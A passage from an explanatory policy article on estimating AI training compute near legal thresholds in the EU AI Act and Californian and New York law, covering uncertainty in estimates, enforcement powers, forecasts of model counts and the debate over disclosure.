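If the median estimate is exactly at the legal threshold, there is an even chance that the model is over it, however precise the estimate is. To be 95% sure that the model is over, an estimator needs a median that exceeds the threshold by the label's full uncertainty factor, which means 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a "Confident" estimate and 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a "Speculative" one. Even when a "Speculative" estimate is half the threshold, there is still more than one chance in three that the model is over.

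The same estimate can be nearly useless for one law and quite informative for another. For example, a median estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is five times the EU's threshold, and the chance that the true figure exceeds that threshold is 99%, 87% or 78%, depending on the estimate's confidence label.

A small revision can move an estimate across a legal threshold. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which moved it from just under the EU threshold to right at it. Even under the label with the narrowest error range, this revision raises the probability that the model exceeds the threshold only from 40% to 50%.

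These percentages also depend on the estimation method. For GPT-4.5, the hardware calculation gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to within a factor of about 2.2, which implies a 98% chance that training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to within a factor of five, which implies a 32% chance. Quoting either percentage alone would suggest much more certainty than the evidence supports.

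### What developers must calculate

Developers in the EU have to estimate a model's compute before its main training run begins. If they expect it to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how they got it. If they expect it to stay below that threshold, they must keep monitoring it, including after release.

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. It describes the two methods that Epoch AI mainly uses, which are counting operations and estimating from the hardware used.

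For large dense models, the guidelines estimate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the total number of parameters. A developer who applied this formula to a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2 would get almost ten times the EU threshold, although the model's true compute is well below it. Erben and colleagues specify that N should count only active parameters. They also found that the simple formula is close enough for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the formula.

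Their study recommends that developers report both calculations, because a large gap between the two would suggest a mistake or a false statement. It cites earlier work in which the two methods gave estimates that differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

One of the Commission's own estimates is much less accurate. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission takes 370,000 H100 chip-hours from the model's documentation, assumes 50% utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model that small would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either the chips ran far below 50% of their top speed, or they spent much of the time on something else, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate. An outsider can see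 that the two methods disagree but would need the developer's logs to find out why.

Only developers can realistically estimate training compute to within 30%, because they have records of chip use, the exact token count, the number format, and the amount of text they generated and discarded. With that margin, the error range includes the legal threshold only for reported figures between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For an outside estimate labelled "Likely", the 90% interval includes the threshold for any figure from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

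Even developers' records have gaps. Erben and colleagues say that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so collecting a log from every chip would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages. When two programs share a chip, its utilisation reading can't be split between them, which makes it hard to subtract work that the Commission doesn't count, such as training a separate model to grade answers.

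### What outside estimates can do in enforcement

Under the EU's rules, an outside estimate is most useful as a reason to ask the developer for information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. A regulator that suspects a model is above the threshold can ask for the developer's own figures, so it doesn't have to prove this from API prices.

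If a developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the Commission to a model. An outside estimate might prompt the Commission or the panel to look into a model, but the Commission would need better evidence to designate it or fine the developer. The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is less worthwhile to argue at length over a borderline estimate.

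Outside estimates could help a small regulator decide what to investigate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. Erben and colleagues propose tracking large chip clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The last proposal would also flag honest developers who are efficient, as DeepSeek was with DeepSeek-V2.

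Timing also limits outside estimates. A developer has to notify the Commission before or during training, but outsiders can measure price, speed and recall only once a model is on sale. For a model in training, the only outside evidence is likely to be about chips and electricity. Some models never go on sale, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may still cover them.

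In California and New York, there may be no official compute figure to compare an estimate with. Both states require developers to publish a report on each new model above the threshold, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but developers don't have to state its compute. They may also redact trade secrets. New York's separate disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the office that runs the scheme may ask for more.

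Still, these filings could improve outside estimates. If a developer states that a model is covered by the 10²⁶ definition, outsiders learn a firm lower limit on its training compute. For a "Likely" estimate with a median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ruling out values below 10²⁶ would raise the median to about 2.1 × 10²⁶. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A company's presence on that list would mean that it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10²⁶, but the list would not identify the model.

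By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Outsiders can check revenue fairly well, at least for companies that publish accounts, but they would struggle to tell whether a closed model near the training compute threshold has crossed it.

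### Forecasts of how many models will be covered

Regulators also need to know how many models a threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (median 81). In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively.

Their forecast starts from the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's data on individual models implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply implied 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and used 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, with the largest model taking between 5% and 50% of each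 year's total.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those points would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is only modest support for their forecast, because both forecasts rely on the same database. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies train very large models.

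Neither forecast is a count of the models that the laws will cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model, but a regulator might treat some variants separately. Kumar and Manning note that some models won't be sold in the EU, and that companies that modify a model may have legal duties too.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because of the number of models expected to cross the current one. The higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another option is to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within that range, and they expect this number to stay stable while the number above any fixed threshold climbs. Such a rule would need developers' own figures, because it depends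 on knowing the compute of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the largest run was Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, but 1.3 × 10²⁶ if Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos 5 is right.

### How errors affect trends and counts

A growth rate can be quite accurate even if the individual estimates behind it are poor, because independent errors largely average out. Suppose a database has 100 models spread evenly over five years, each model's training compute is known only to within a factor of ten, and true growth is fivefold a year. If the errors are independent and are the only source of scatter, the measured growth should fall between about 4.3-fold and 5.9-fold a year.

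If training compute grows fivefold a year and a shared error makes every estimate too low by a factor of two, the measured growth rate is still right, but the estimated trend reaches any given threshold about five months late. If the error appears gradually, the measured rate is also wrong. For example, if estimators judged token counts correctly in 2023 but assumed only half the true number by 2026, they would measure that fivefold annual growth as about fourfold.

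Errors in compute estimates distort counts of models above a threshold more than they distort growth rates. If there were 40 models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 4 at 2 × 10²⁶, all with "Confident" estimates, each would have a 15% chance of being placed on the wrong side of 10²⁶. On average, 6 of the 40 would wrongly appear above the line and 0.6 of the 4 below it, so the count would be about nine instead of four. Independent errors cancel in a count only when similar numbers of models are on each side of the line, which is usually not the case near the frontier.

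Missing models are a further problem, since only 44 of the 70 notable new models in 2023 had a compute figure. Epoch AI argues that the gap matters little for its forecasts, because including every notable model would raise the projected total for 2030 only from 140 to 155. This argument is reasonable for the number of models of all sizes but less convincing for the largest models, because the models without figures come disproportionately from the companies with the most chips. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the database was probably still incomplete for that year. If the largest runs of 2026 never get a compute figure, the measured growth at the frontier will be too low.

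### The argument over disclosure

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute in 2023, it cited competition and safety. The competitive reason is easier to assess. Developers choose a model's architecture and dataset size through costly experiments, and a rival who learned these details could skip some of that work. Erben and colleagues report that developers may regard them as proprietary, and that information about chip use is typically less sensitive.

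Developers could compromise by publishing total compute but not the model's size or token count. A total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, or 250 billion and 20 trillion. But a rival who had already estimated the model's size from its price could use the total to work out the token count. The rival would also learn how much performance the developer gets from its compute, which may be the more valuable secret.

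Confidential reporting avoids most of this, and the EU already requires it for models above its threshold. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in the information it collects. But outsiders can't check the figures or use them in research, so forecasters would still have to work from estimates, and the public would have to trust a small office to notice a false report. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that voluntary reporting by developers was not consistent or sufficient, but the law doesn't require developers to report a compute figure, publicly or privately.

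Developers could also publish a compute range, with the ranges divided at the legal thresholds, such as 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ or 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone could then see whether a model was above or below a threshold. The geometric midpoint of each range would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true value, a smaller margin of error than Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows. Rivals would learn less from a range than from an exact total.
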